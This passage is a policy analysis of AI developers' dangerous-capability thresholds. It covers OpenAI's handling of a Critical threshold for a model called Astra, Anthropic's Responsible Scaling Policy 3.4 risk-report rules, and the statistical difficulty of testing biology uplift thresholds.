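Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but the company still applied the existing Critical threshold to Astra in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, two days after the company said the model met the threshold. Meeting the threshold delayed the release and led to stronger safeguards, but didn't prevent the release.

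Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, includes rules for publishing risk reports and having outsiders review them. In a written report, a developer can weigh access, safeguards and defences together, which it can't do by comparing a model with experts. Google DeepMind's idea of setting the pass mark below the dangerous level could also work with thresholds based on uplift, but the company would need to know how quickly uplift rises as models improve.

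Thresholds based on uplift are hard to test. OpenAI's High threshold for biology requires "meaningful" help but doesn't give a number. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, raising a novice's chance of success from 1% to 3% would surely be meaningful. By the formula above, a trial would need about 760 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, almost ten times as many as RAND had.
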